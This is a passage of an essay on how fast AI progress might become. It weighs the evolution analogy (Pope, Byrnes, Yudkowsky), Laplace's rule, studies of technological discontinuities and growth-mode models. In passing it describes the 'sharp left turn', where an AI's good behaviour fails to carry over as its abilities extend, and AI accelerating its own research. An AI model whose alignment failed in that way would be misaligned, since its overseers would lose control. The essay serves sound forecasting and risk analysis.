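AI output grows at the same rate throughout, but total output seems to take off in year 3 or 4. Total output almost doubles in the first four years, and would fully double if human output also grew slightly, so this example only just counts as slow.

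In the 2021 debate, Christiano described AI that makes the whole field of AI research twice as fast. He thought the speed might double again after another six months, then after three. If each wait were half as long as the one before, they would add up to

6 + 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + … = 12 months.

Real research would run into some limit before the end of that year. An observer who extrapolated from the previous year's rate would still greatly underestimate progress, even though every step in the sequence comes with warning. METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing at about twice its historical rate is close to Christiano's first step, but it covers one company instead of the whole field.

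### A gain that may happen only once

Pope, an AI researcher, put the sudden change in human abilities down to culture. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argued that other animals learn a great deal during their lives, but that this knowledge dies with them and only their genes carry over. (The "sharp left turn" is a name for the moment when an AI's abilities suddenly extend to many new fields while, according to the people who predict it, its good behaviour fails to carry over.) Humans found a way to keep some of what each generation learned. Pope assumed that a brain makes two updates a second, that a generation lasts 20 years, and that only one part in 10,000 of what people learn survives them:

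2 updates a second × 20 years ≈ 1.2 billion updates

1.2 billion ÷ 10,000 = 120,000.

Natural selection makes one update per generation, so culture would advance about 100,000 times as fast. On this account, individual brains improved smoothly, and abilities rose sharply only when culture kept most of what people learned from being lost.

AI developers don't waste learning on that scale. They put most of their computing power into one long training run, and the text they use already contains much of what human culture has accumulated. They usually train each new model from scratch, but it also uses several times as much computing power as the last. If each model uses four times as much as its predecessor, all the earlier ones together used

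1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + … = 1/3

as much as the newest. Even a developer who could perfectly reuse all that earlier training would gain only a third, compared with Pope's factor of 100,000 for culture.

Pope also considered methods in which one training process shapes a second learner that then learns by itself, as evolution shaped brains. One such method used 10 to 40 times as much computing power on the second learner as on the first process. Other researchers later removed almost all of the second learner's computing and got about the same results. Pope compared people who forecast AI from human evolution to engineers who worry that their cars will explode because another firm's cars did, when that firm had used land mines as hubcaps. He concluded that people should not use human evolution to forecast AI at all, even as an illustration.

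His calculation fits the archaeological record poorly. If culture advanced 100,000 times as fast as genes, it would have advanced as far in each 20-year generation as genes do in two million years. Paige and Perreault estimate that hominins relied on cumulative culture at least 600,000 years ago, but new techniques were still appearing tens of thousands of years apart. At first, then, each generation can have added almost nothing new that lasted. Other animals, such as the nut-cracking chimpanzees, also keep some of what they learn.

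So culture may have become powerful through better copying instead of starting from nothing. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* cites experiments by Lewis and Laland, which suggest that the value of culture rises steeply as copying becomes more accurate. If each learner has a probability *p* of copying a skill correctly, the skill lasts on average for

1 / (1 − *p*) generations.

That is 10 generations at 90%, 20 at 95% and 100 at 99%, so a small improvement in copying could have a large effect. Computers already copy text and weights almost perfectly, so AI can't make this gain again. This supports Pope's conclusion, even if his story about early humans is too simple.

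### Inheriting knowledge and adding to it

Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, accepted that language models take in human knowledge on a large scale, but argued that Pope had explained only part of what culture does. People also have to select good ideas over bad ones and keep building on the good ones. Byrnes suggested that a group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics, even though nobody had given them any new data.

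AI systems can do something similar where a program can check the answer. AlphaZero could learn chess by playing against itself because the rules determine who has won, and software can check a formal mathematical proof. No comparable check exists for law, business or military strategy. People in these fields rely heavily on judging whether an idea makes sense, and their judgement can improve with practice. Byrnes thought an AI that had this ability and could retain what it worked out could go far beyond existing human knowledge.

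In his view, public models in early 2025 could not do this to any significant degree. A person can discard a wrong belief for good, but a language model's weights stayed the same when it corrected itself during a conversation, so the correction was lost when the conversation ended. This loss is quite like the waste that Pope described in animals. Developers can reduce it by training new models on useful conversations, and some experimental agents already keep archives of their earlier versions. Observers can measure how much these methods preserve, which may give them some warning if AI systems begin to build on their own discoveries. AI's recent successes in mathematics are weaker evidence of such a change, because mathematics is the field where answers are easiest to check.

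Byrnes thought evolution was a poor analogy for training AI and proposed a different one. His objection to Pope was that AI systems could still make a very large gain even though they had already inherited human culture.

Pope agreed that progress could become very fast in other ways. AI could contribute more to AI research than people do, or it could collect its own data, for instance by running biology experiments much faster than human scientists. He expected both to be less abrupt than the rise of human culture, and expected new abilities to appear only in areas where the training data had expanded. Byrnes objected that this treats data as the main limit. Some scientists learn far more than others from the same number of measurements, and it may be possible to make many discoveries from existing papers that nobody has analysed well. The abruptness of the change therefore depends partly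 on how much AI's judgement can improve without new data, which neither of them measured.

### Rivals that can copy each other

Hanson objects that AI companies can acquire each other's improvements, whereas the changes that transformed human brains could not spread to chimpanzees. Companies can read each other's papers, hire each other's staff and sometimes train a model on a rival's output. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes the gradual process that Hanson expected, in which many people build on each other's inventions over decades, as they did from mechanical gears to the steam engine and the railway.

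Yudkowsky's counterexample is AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, which did far better than specialists expected. He thought its ingredients had probably been scattered around the field, but that only DeepMind knew how to combine them. Copying a method can require skill as well as information, and companies can keep both to themselves for a while. The leading language-model developers have nevertheless stayed close to one another in capability, as Hanson would have predicted.

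Hanson's point is much better evidence about the gap between rivals than about the progress of AI as a whole. A large improvement makes one system much better if the company that developed it keeps it secret, but makes all of them much better if it spreads within months. Farming and writing had a larger effect because they spread between human groups. It is therefore consistent to agree with Hanson that no single AI will leave the others far behind and still expect the whole field to advance quickly.

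### Which conclusions need the comparison?

Even if training does not resemble evolution, the argument about early humans still supports its weak conclusion, that a poor record does not by itself rule out very large gains. Trapaucius, the sceptical machine in Yudkowsky's dialogue, relied on a rule that allowed no exceptions, and humans are an exception however they came about. Pope's advice never to use evolution, even as an illustration, therefore goes too far. An observer could avoid the counterexample with a narrower rule, such as that systems trained by gradient descent always improve steadily, but would need evidence from those systems to support it.

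Yudkowsky's claim that a small change in design can bring many abilities at once depends more on the comparison. It requires that the designs AI developers can reach resemble brains in how they respond to small changes. Predicting when such a change will happen or how abrupt it will be also requires the search for designs to work in a similar way. The differences that Christiano and Pope describe make this doubtful. Researchers also disagree about how much larger brains, language, social learning and population each contributed to human abilities, so nobody can yet check whether the same causes are at work in AI. This uncertainty affects Pope's advice to ignore evolution, which he gives only on the condition that people understand what happened to humans and know that it doesn't apply.

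Other arguments for rapid progress don't involve evolution. One is Klurl's estimate of how much thinking humans had time for. Another is that AI will greatly speed up its own development, which depends on how much of the research it can do and what still limits that research. Christiano, Pope and Yudkowsky all thought this feedback could become powerful, though Yudkowsky expected it to take hold within a month or even an hour of AI becoming mediocre at improving itself.

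## How likely should an observer think a break in the trend is?

The weak form of the argument from early humans shows only that a very large gain can follow a period of slow progress. To estimate the probability of such a break, an observer also needs to know how often one follows slow progress.

### Choosing cases by their outcome

Chimpanzees, Neanderthals and pilot whales had tools or large brains, as early humans did, but they never built cities, so nobody writes dialogues about a visitor who tries to predict their future.

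Suppose 200 lineages once had a record like that of early humans, and one of them went on to build cities. The true frequency is then 0.5%. Someone who searches only for slow starts that led to great achievements will find a frequency of 100%, and would find the same if the true frequency were one in a million. To avoid this error, an observer has to choose cases by their early records, before finding out what happened next.

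Humans looking back on their own history have a further problem. Suppose cities arise either in half of all toolmaking lineages or in one in a million. A visitor who picks a lineage at random and finds cities has strong evidence that they are common, because this result would then be 500,000 times as likely. But a historian working in a library belongs to a species that built cities, and so is certain to find them in its past either way. The discovery is therefore almost no evidence about how common they are. (Some philosophers argue that the historian's existence is itself evidence that cities are common, because there would then be more historians.)

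### Starting from a record without breaks

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule for estimating the chance of an event from its record. If it has happened *s* times in *n* trials, the chance that it will happen in the next trial is

(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

Arbital's *Laplace's Rule of Succession* explains the reasoning with billiard balls. Someone rolls one ball across a table, then rolls others and notes whether each stops to the left or right of the first. Before anyone looks, every left-to-right order of the balls is equally likely.

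An observer of early humans can use the same idea. The observer divides the last million years into a thousand blocks of a thousand years, finds no break in any of them, and wants to know the chance of a break in the next twenty. This is like rolling a thousand balls that all stop to the right of the first, then rolling twenty more. Each of the 1,021 balls is equally likely to end up furthest left, so the chance that one of the new balls does is

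20 ÷ 1,021 ≈ 2%.

Now suppose the observer notices something new, such as decorated tools, and judges that it is ten times as likely to appear shortly before a break as at other times. The odds of a break were 20 to 1,001. The sign multiplies them by ten, to 200 to 1,001, and the chance becomes

200 ÷ 1,201 ≈ 17%.

The observer should still expect no break, but it is now more than eight times as likely as before.

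### How much depends on the choices

Both the starting chance and the strength of the sign make a large difference:

| Chance before the sign | Sign 3 times as likely before a break | 10 times | 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.6% | 2% | 17% |
| 2% | 6% | 17% | 67% |
| 10% | 25% | 53% | 92% |

An observer who has never seen a break can measure how often the sign appears in ordinary times, but not how often it comes before a break. If it appeared in one in five of the quiet blocks, it can be at most five times as likely before a break. Trapaucius's complaint that slow progress always includes some novelty is a strong one here, because a sign that nearly always appears should hardly change the odds of a break.

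The starting chance of 2% is also debatable. Laplace's rule gives a 50% chance to an event in its first trial, and *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* argues that it tends to overestimate the chance of unprecedented events. For example, an observer who applied the rule from the first flaked stone tools, 3.3 million years ago, would initially have given a 95% chance of a break within 20,000 years. By repeating the forecast every 20,000 years, the observer would have made 165 forecasts and expected more than five breaks, but only one on the scale of cities occurred.

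The article suggests using similar cases to set the chance of a break in the first trial. If the observer starts with a chance of one in 1,000 per block, then after a thousand blocks without a break, the chance of one in the next twenty is about 1%. With a starting chance of one in 10,000, it is about 0.2%. The estimate also depends on what counts as a break. If the observer counts Levallois tools, the prepared cores of about 400,000 years ago, as a break, the record contains one in a thousand blocks, and Laplace's rule gives about a 4% chance of another in the next twenty.

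A report from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy found severe problems with applying Laplace's rule to AI that matches people's general abilities. It replaced the rule with a family of rules that need four inputs: the chance of success in the first trial, a number that controls how quickly failures lower the estimate, the date when the trials start, and what counts as a trial.

The start date alone can change the answer greatly. Counting from 1956, when AI became a field of research, gives 70 years without success by 2026, and Laplace's rule then puts the chance of success in the next ten years at 10 ÷ 81, or about 12%. Counting from 2012, when modern neural networks began their rapid rise, gives 14 years and a chance of 10 ÷ 25, or 40%. Epoch AI's *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* proposes a version that gives the same answer whether one counts in years or days, but warns that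 the rule does particularly badly when people have watched for only a short time and have other reasons to expect a long wait.

A reader of *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* suggested another correction. As an event approaches, more people want to know when it will happen. If their number doubles at regular intervals, about half of them will live within the last doubling period before the event, so a forecaster picked at random should expect it soon. However, the few forecasters of 1960 could have used the same reasoning to conclude that the event was near, and the reasoning assumes that the event will eventually happen.

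### How often does technology jump?

A reference class is a set of similar cases from which an observer estimates how often something happens. One possible reference class for a break in AI progress is the history of other technologies. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) looked for sudden jumps in 38 technological trends.

The researchers measured each jump by how many years early it came. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. If a new machine now reaches 800, that is 100 years of progress in five years, so the jump came 95 years early. They called a jump large if it was at least 100 years early, and robust if the earlier trend was clear enough to show that the new result was well outside it.

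Twenty of the trends contained a jump of at least ten years, and 12 (32%) contained one that was both large and robust. The large, robust jumps all came from ten events, including the first great Egyptian pyramid, the first two working telegraph cables across the Atlantic and the first nuclear weapons (Grace, 2020). Explosives had become roughly four times as powerful for their weight over about a thousand years before the first nuclear weapons, which were more than 2,000 times as powerful for their weight as the best earlier explosives. The two AI trends in the survey, chess ratings and errors in recognising images, contained no jump of ten years or more.

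The 32% is too high for technology in general, because the researchers looked where they expected to find jumps. They collected about ninety suggestions from the public and other sources (AI Impacts, 2019). Discover reported that the project offered people between $50 and $500 for strong historical examples. AI Impacts says its figure is at best an upper limit.

*A prior for technological discontinuities* tried to avoid this bias by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list compiled without jumps in mind. Its author judged that 19 had made a jump, 13 might have, and 18 probably had not. Twelve of the 50 technologies (24%) had made a big jump. The author guessed that about a third of these jumps would pass AI Impacts' test for large, robust jumps, which gives 8% of the technologies. This is a better way to choose cases, but the judgements came from one person's quick reading, and the author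 admits that somebody interested in jumps may see too many of them.

The yearly rate of jumps is even harder to estimate. The average wait for a big jump was 1,055 years when measured from the first mention of each technology, or about a 0.1% chance per year. That average includes centuries in which people wrote about flying but had no way to do it. When measured from 1750, or from the technology's beginning if that was later, the average wait was 88 years, or about a 1% chance per year.

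The size of a jump depends on which curve researchers extend. The steamship *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend, but only 11 or 13 years ahead of the steeper, accelerating curve that naval ships had been following. An observer who extended the steeper curve would have expected ships to become arbitrarily large within about another decade, but by many measures it took forty years for anyone to build a ship bigger than the *Great Eastern*.

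Measuring jumps in years also makes them look small in a fast-moving field. A commenter on *A prior for technological discontinuities* imagined a secret AI project that cost a trillion dollars, about 10,000 times as much as the largest projects of the time. Computing power was then growing so quickly that the project would have been only about four years ahead of the trend. An observer of AI could therefore correctly expect no hundred-year jump and still be unprepared for a very large change.

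Another commenter objected that people can make almost any development look continuous afterwards by finding the right graph. He asked whether the improvement of large ships was continuous from the Aztecs' point of view. The shipbuilders' records might show steady progress, but the Aztecs had no access to them.

Growth rates changed sharply in 15 of the trends in the survey, and in 14 of these at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace describes this as a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, an observer who has just seen a jump should expect further fast progress instead of a return to the old rate.

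### Extrapolating the breaks themselves

Hanson (2000), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, looked for a pattern in the breaks of a single trend, the total output of the world economy. He fitted estimates for the last two million years with a series of growth modes, periods in which the economy doubles at regular intervals. For comparison, he added the earlier growth in the size of the largest animal brains.

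| What grows | Doubling time | Speed compared with the previous mode |
|---|---|---|
| Largest animal brains | 34 million years | – |
| Hunting economy | 224,000 years | about 150 times |
| Farming economy | 909 years | about 250 times |
| Industrial economy | 6.3 years | about 140 times |

The figure for industry is the rate the model predicts once the transition from farming is complete. If the next mode is faster than industry by one of the same three factors, the world economy will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks.

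To estimate when the next mode might begin, Hanson assumed that the economy grows by a similar factor during each mode. From the two earlier economic modes, he estimated that the change should have come in 1976 or 1996, and from the growth of brains, he estimated 2072. A slightly different assumption gave 2067, 2075 or 2120. He accepts that these results are far-fetched, but points out that similar predictions made before farming or industry would have seemed just as far-fetched.

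Hanson's method allows for breaks in the trend, unlike an ordinary extrapolation of economic growth. But it relies on only three factors, one of which compares an economy with brains. The cases are also selected by outcome, since they all lie on the path that led to the modern economy. Another model in the same paper, a sum of four exponential curves, fits the data almost as well. It gives a next doubling time from less than three weeks to four years.

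Hanson also tested both models using only data up to 1900. World output grew 37-fold in the twentieth century. The four-curve model predicted 35-fold growth, while his preferred model predicted 22-fold, mainly because it dated the transition to industry about forty years later than when it was fitted to all the data. He concluded that the method is less reliable for timing than for growth rates. The preferred model has since overestimated growth. It implies that output should have doubled in about 13 years at the start of this century, but doubling took 19. In the abstract of his final version, from December 2000, Hanson wrote only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century.

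Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fits the same history without separate modes. In his model, a larger economy grows faster. Leaving out random shocks and a smaller term, the relationship is

growth rate = *s* × (size of the economy)^*B*,

where *s* is a constant and *B* is about 0.55. Each doubling then takes 2^−0.55, or about 0.68, times as long as the one before. After a doubling that took 19 years, the next ones would take 13, 9 and 6 years, and so on. Infinitely many of these doublings would fit into about 41 years, so output would become infinite around 2060. Roodman's full model gives a median date of 2047.

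Nothing physical can become infinite, and Roodman does not expect the world economy to. He takes the result as a sign that it may be less stable than the last two centuries suggest. Growth could rise enormously, most likely because of AI, or the economy could collapse. An earlier forecast from this kind of curve shows why the date should not be taken literally. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues calculated that the human population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026, but by 2020 population growth had slowed to about 1% a year.

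The early figures may be too poor to support either model. *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* reports that a widely used set of estimates for 10,000 to 400 BC comes from one speculative paragraph in an older book. It finds very little evidence of steady acceleration before the Industrial Revolution, and argues that a single change around that time fits at least as well. A commenter replied that growth since 1500 does look like continuous acceleration. He added that a model with separate modes has more adjustable numbers, so a close fit is less impressive. If there was only one change, an observer has no series of breaks to extrapolate from.

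### Reference classes and causes

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky recommended checking any forecast based on the details of a case against what usually happens in similar cases. Roodman calls the first approach the inside view and the second the outside view, and thinks forecasters should use both. The outside view makes forecasters somewhat less likely to be misled by a vivid story, but the result depends on which cases they count as similar. AI is a technology, so an observer might start from the 8% in *A prior for technological discontinuities*. But AI may also be the start of a new growth mode, in which case Hanson's series suggests a far greater change.

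An observer can also choose a reference class to suit a conclusion. In *An Analogy For The State Of AI*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks compares current AI to early aeroplanes and human-level AI to reaching the Moon. In his analogy, better aeroplanes will transform the world but never reach the Moon, because that requires rockets. Brooks says he "started with the beliefs, and then found an analogy that works". He uses it to explain why he doubts forecasts that human-level AI is two, three or even seven decades away. Yet people walked on the Moon in 1969, 66 years after the first powered flight, so the same analogy could support the seven-decade forecast.

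An observer who understands the causes of a trend can predict much better than one who only counts past cases. Laplace used only 5,000 years of sunrises to calculate odds of about 1.8 million to one that the sun would rise the next day. Arbital points out that this calculation is inappropriate given what we know about the physics of the sun. Someone who knows that the sun has fuel for billions of years can be far more confident that it will rise tomorrow.

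An observer who knows what drives a trend can also predict a jump in it. Grace describes how intercontinental missiles suddenly cut the time a weapon took to cross the Atlantic in the 1950s. An unpowered missile has to travel at about 7,000 knots to get that far, while aeroplanes flew at a few hundred. Rockets were also improving faster than aeroplanes. An observer who knew this could have predicted that crossing speeds would jump as soon as rockets had enough range, although the record of crossing speeds showed no sign of it.

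But a theory can be wrong. Superconductors are materials that lose all electrical resistance when cold enough. Physicists thought their best theory ruled out superconductivity at temperatures higher than about 30 kelvin (30 degrees Celsius above absolute zero), but in 1987 researchers found a material that superconducts above 90 kelvin. Geoffrey Hinton's prediction about radiologists also came from causal reasoning, but he predicted a break that didn't happen.

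The two methods can be combined in the earlier calculation by taking the starting odds from the reference class and using the causal evidence to decide how much to multiply them. AI Impacts first judged that a large jump would be quite unlikely for a technology about which nobody knew anything special. It then reviewed arguments that AI is different and found them uncompelling, though not decisively so. METR's estimate that AI has begun to speed up its own development is causal evidence of this kind. Nobody can say from experience how much it should multiply the odds, because no earlier technology has sped up its own development with so little human help.

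### Acting on a small probability

An observer can think a break unlikely and still have good reason to prepare for it. Suppose a break would cause a loss of 1,000 units, and a precaution costing one unit would halve that loss. At a probability of 2%, the precaution saves on average

0.02 × 500 = 10 units,

which is ten times its cost. It is worth taking whenever the probability is above 0.2%. Two observers who put the chance at 1% and 17% disagree greatly about the future, but both should take it.

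A precaution can also be sensible even though it usually proves unnecessary. If an observer paid one unit in each of 165 periods and the break came in the last, the precautions would cost 165 units and save 500. If the loss were only 200 units, they would save 100, which is less than they cost. The observer therefore has to weigh the number of false alarms against the size of the loss.

Critics can object that this reasoning could justify any precaution, because there is no upper limit on the loss a person can imagine. Suppose an event has a probability of one in ten billion, and somebody claims that it would cause a loss of 100 trillion units. A precaution that halved the loss would save 5,000 units on average, so this reasoning would justify spending almost that much on it. Claiming a larger loss would justify spending more.

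The usual reply is that the argument applies only when the probability isn't tiny. People rarely have evidence that distinguishes one chance in ten billion from one in ten trillion, so the result depends on an invented number. They also usually can't rule out that the precaution itself would cause the disaster. Even a rough estimate of a few per cent, based on a long record or a survey of similar cases, is much easier to check.

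This reply doesn't give an exact cutoff, and the size of a probability matters as well as the quality of the evidence for it. Dutch engineers have designed some sea defences to withstand a storm expected only once in 10,000 years. The chance of such a storm is far below 1% a year, but they can estimate it from tide records and knowledge of how storms raise the sea.

Precautions can also do harm, which should be weighed against their benefits. If a medicine is delayed because of an unlikely side effect, people who needed it may die. When estimates range from 0.2% to 17%, the easiest precautions to justify are those that take few resources or are easy to reverse, such as watching the system more closely, because they are worthwhile over most of that range.
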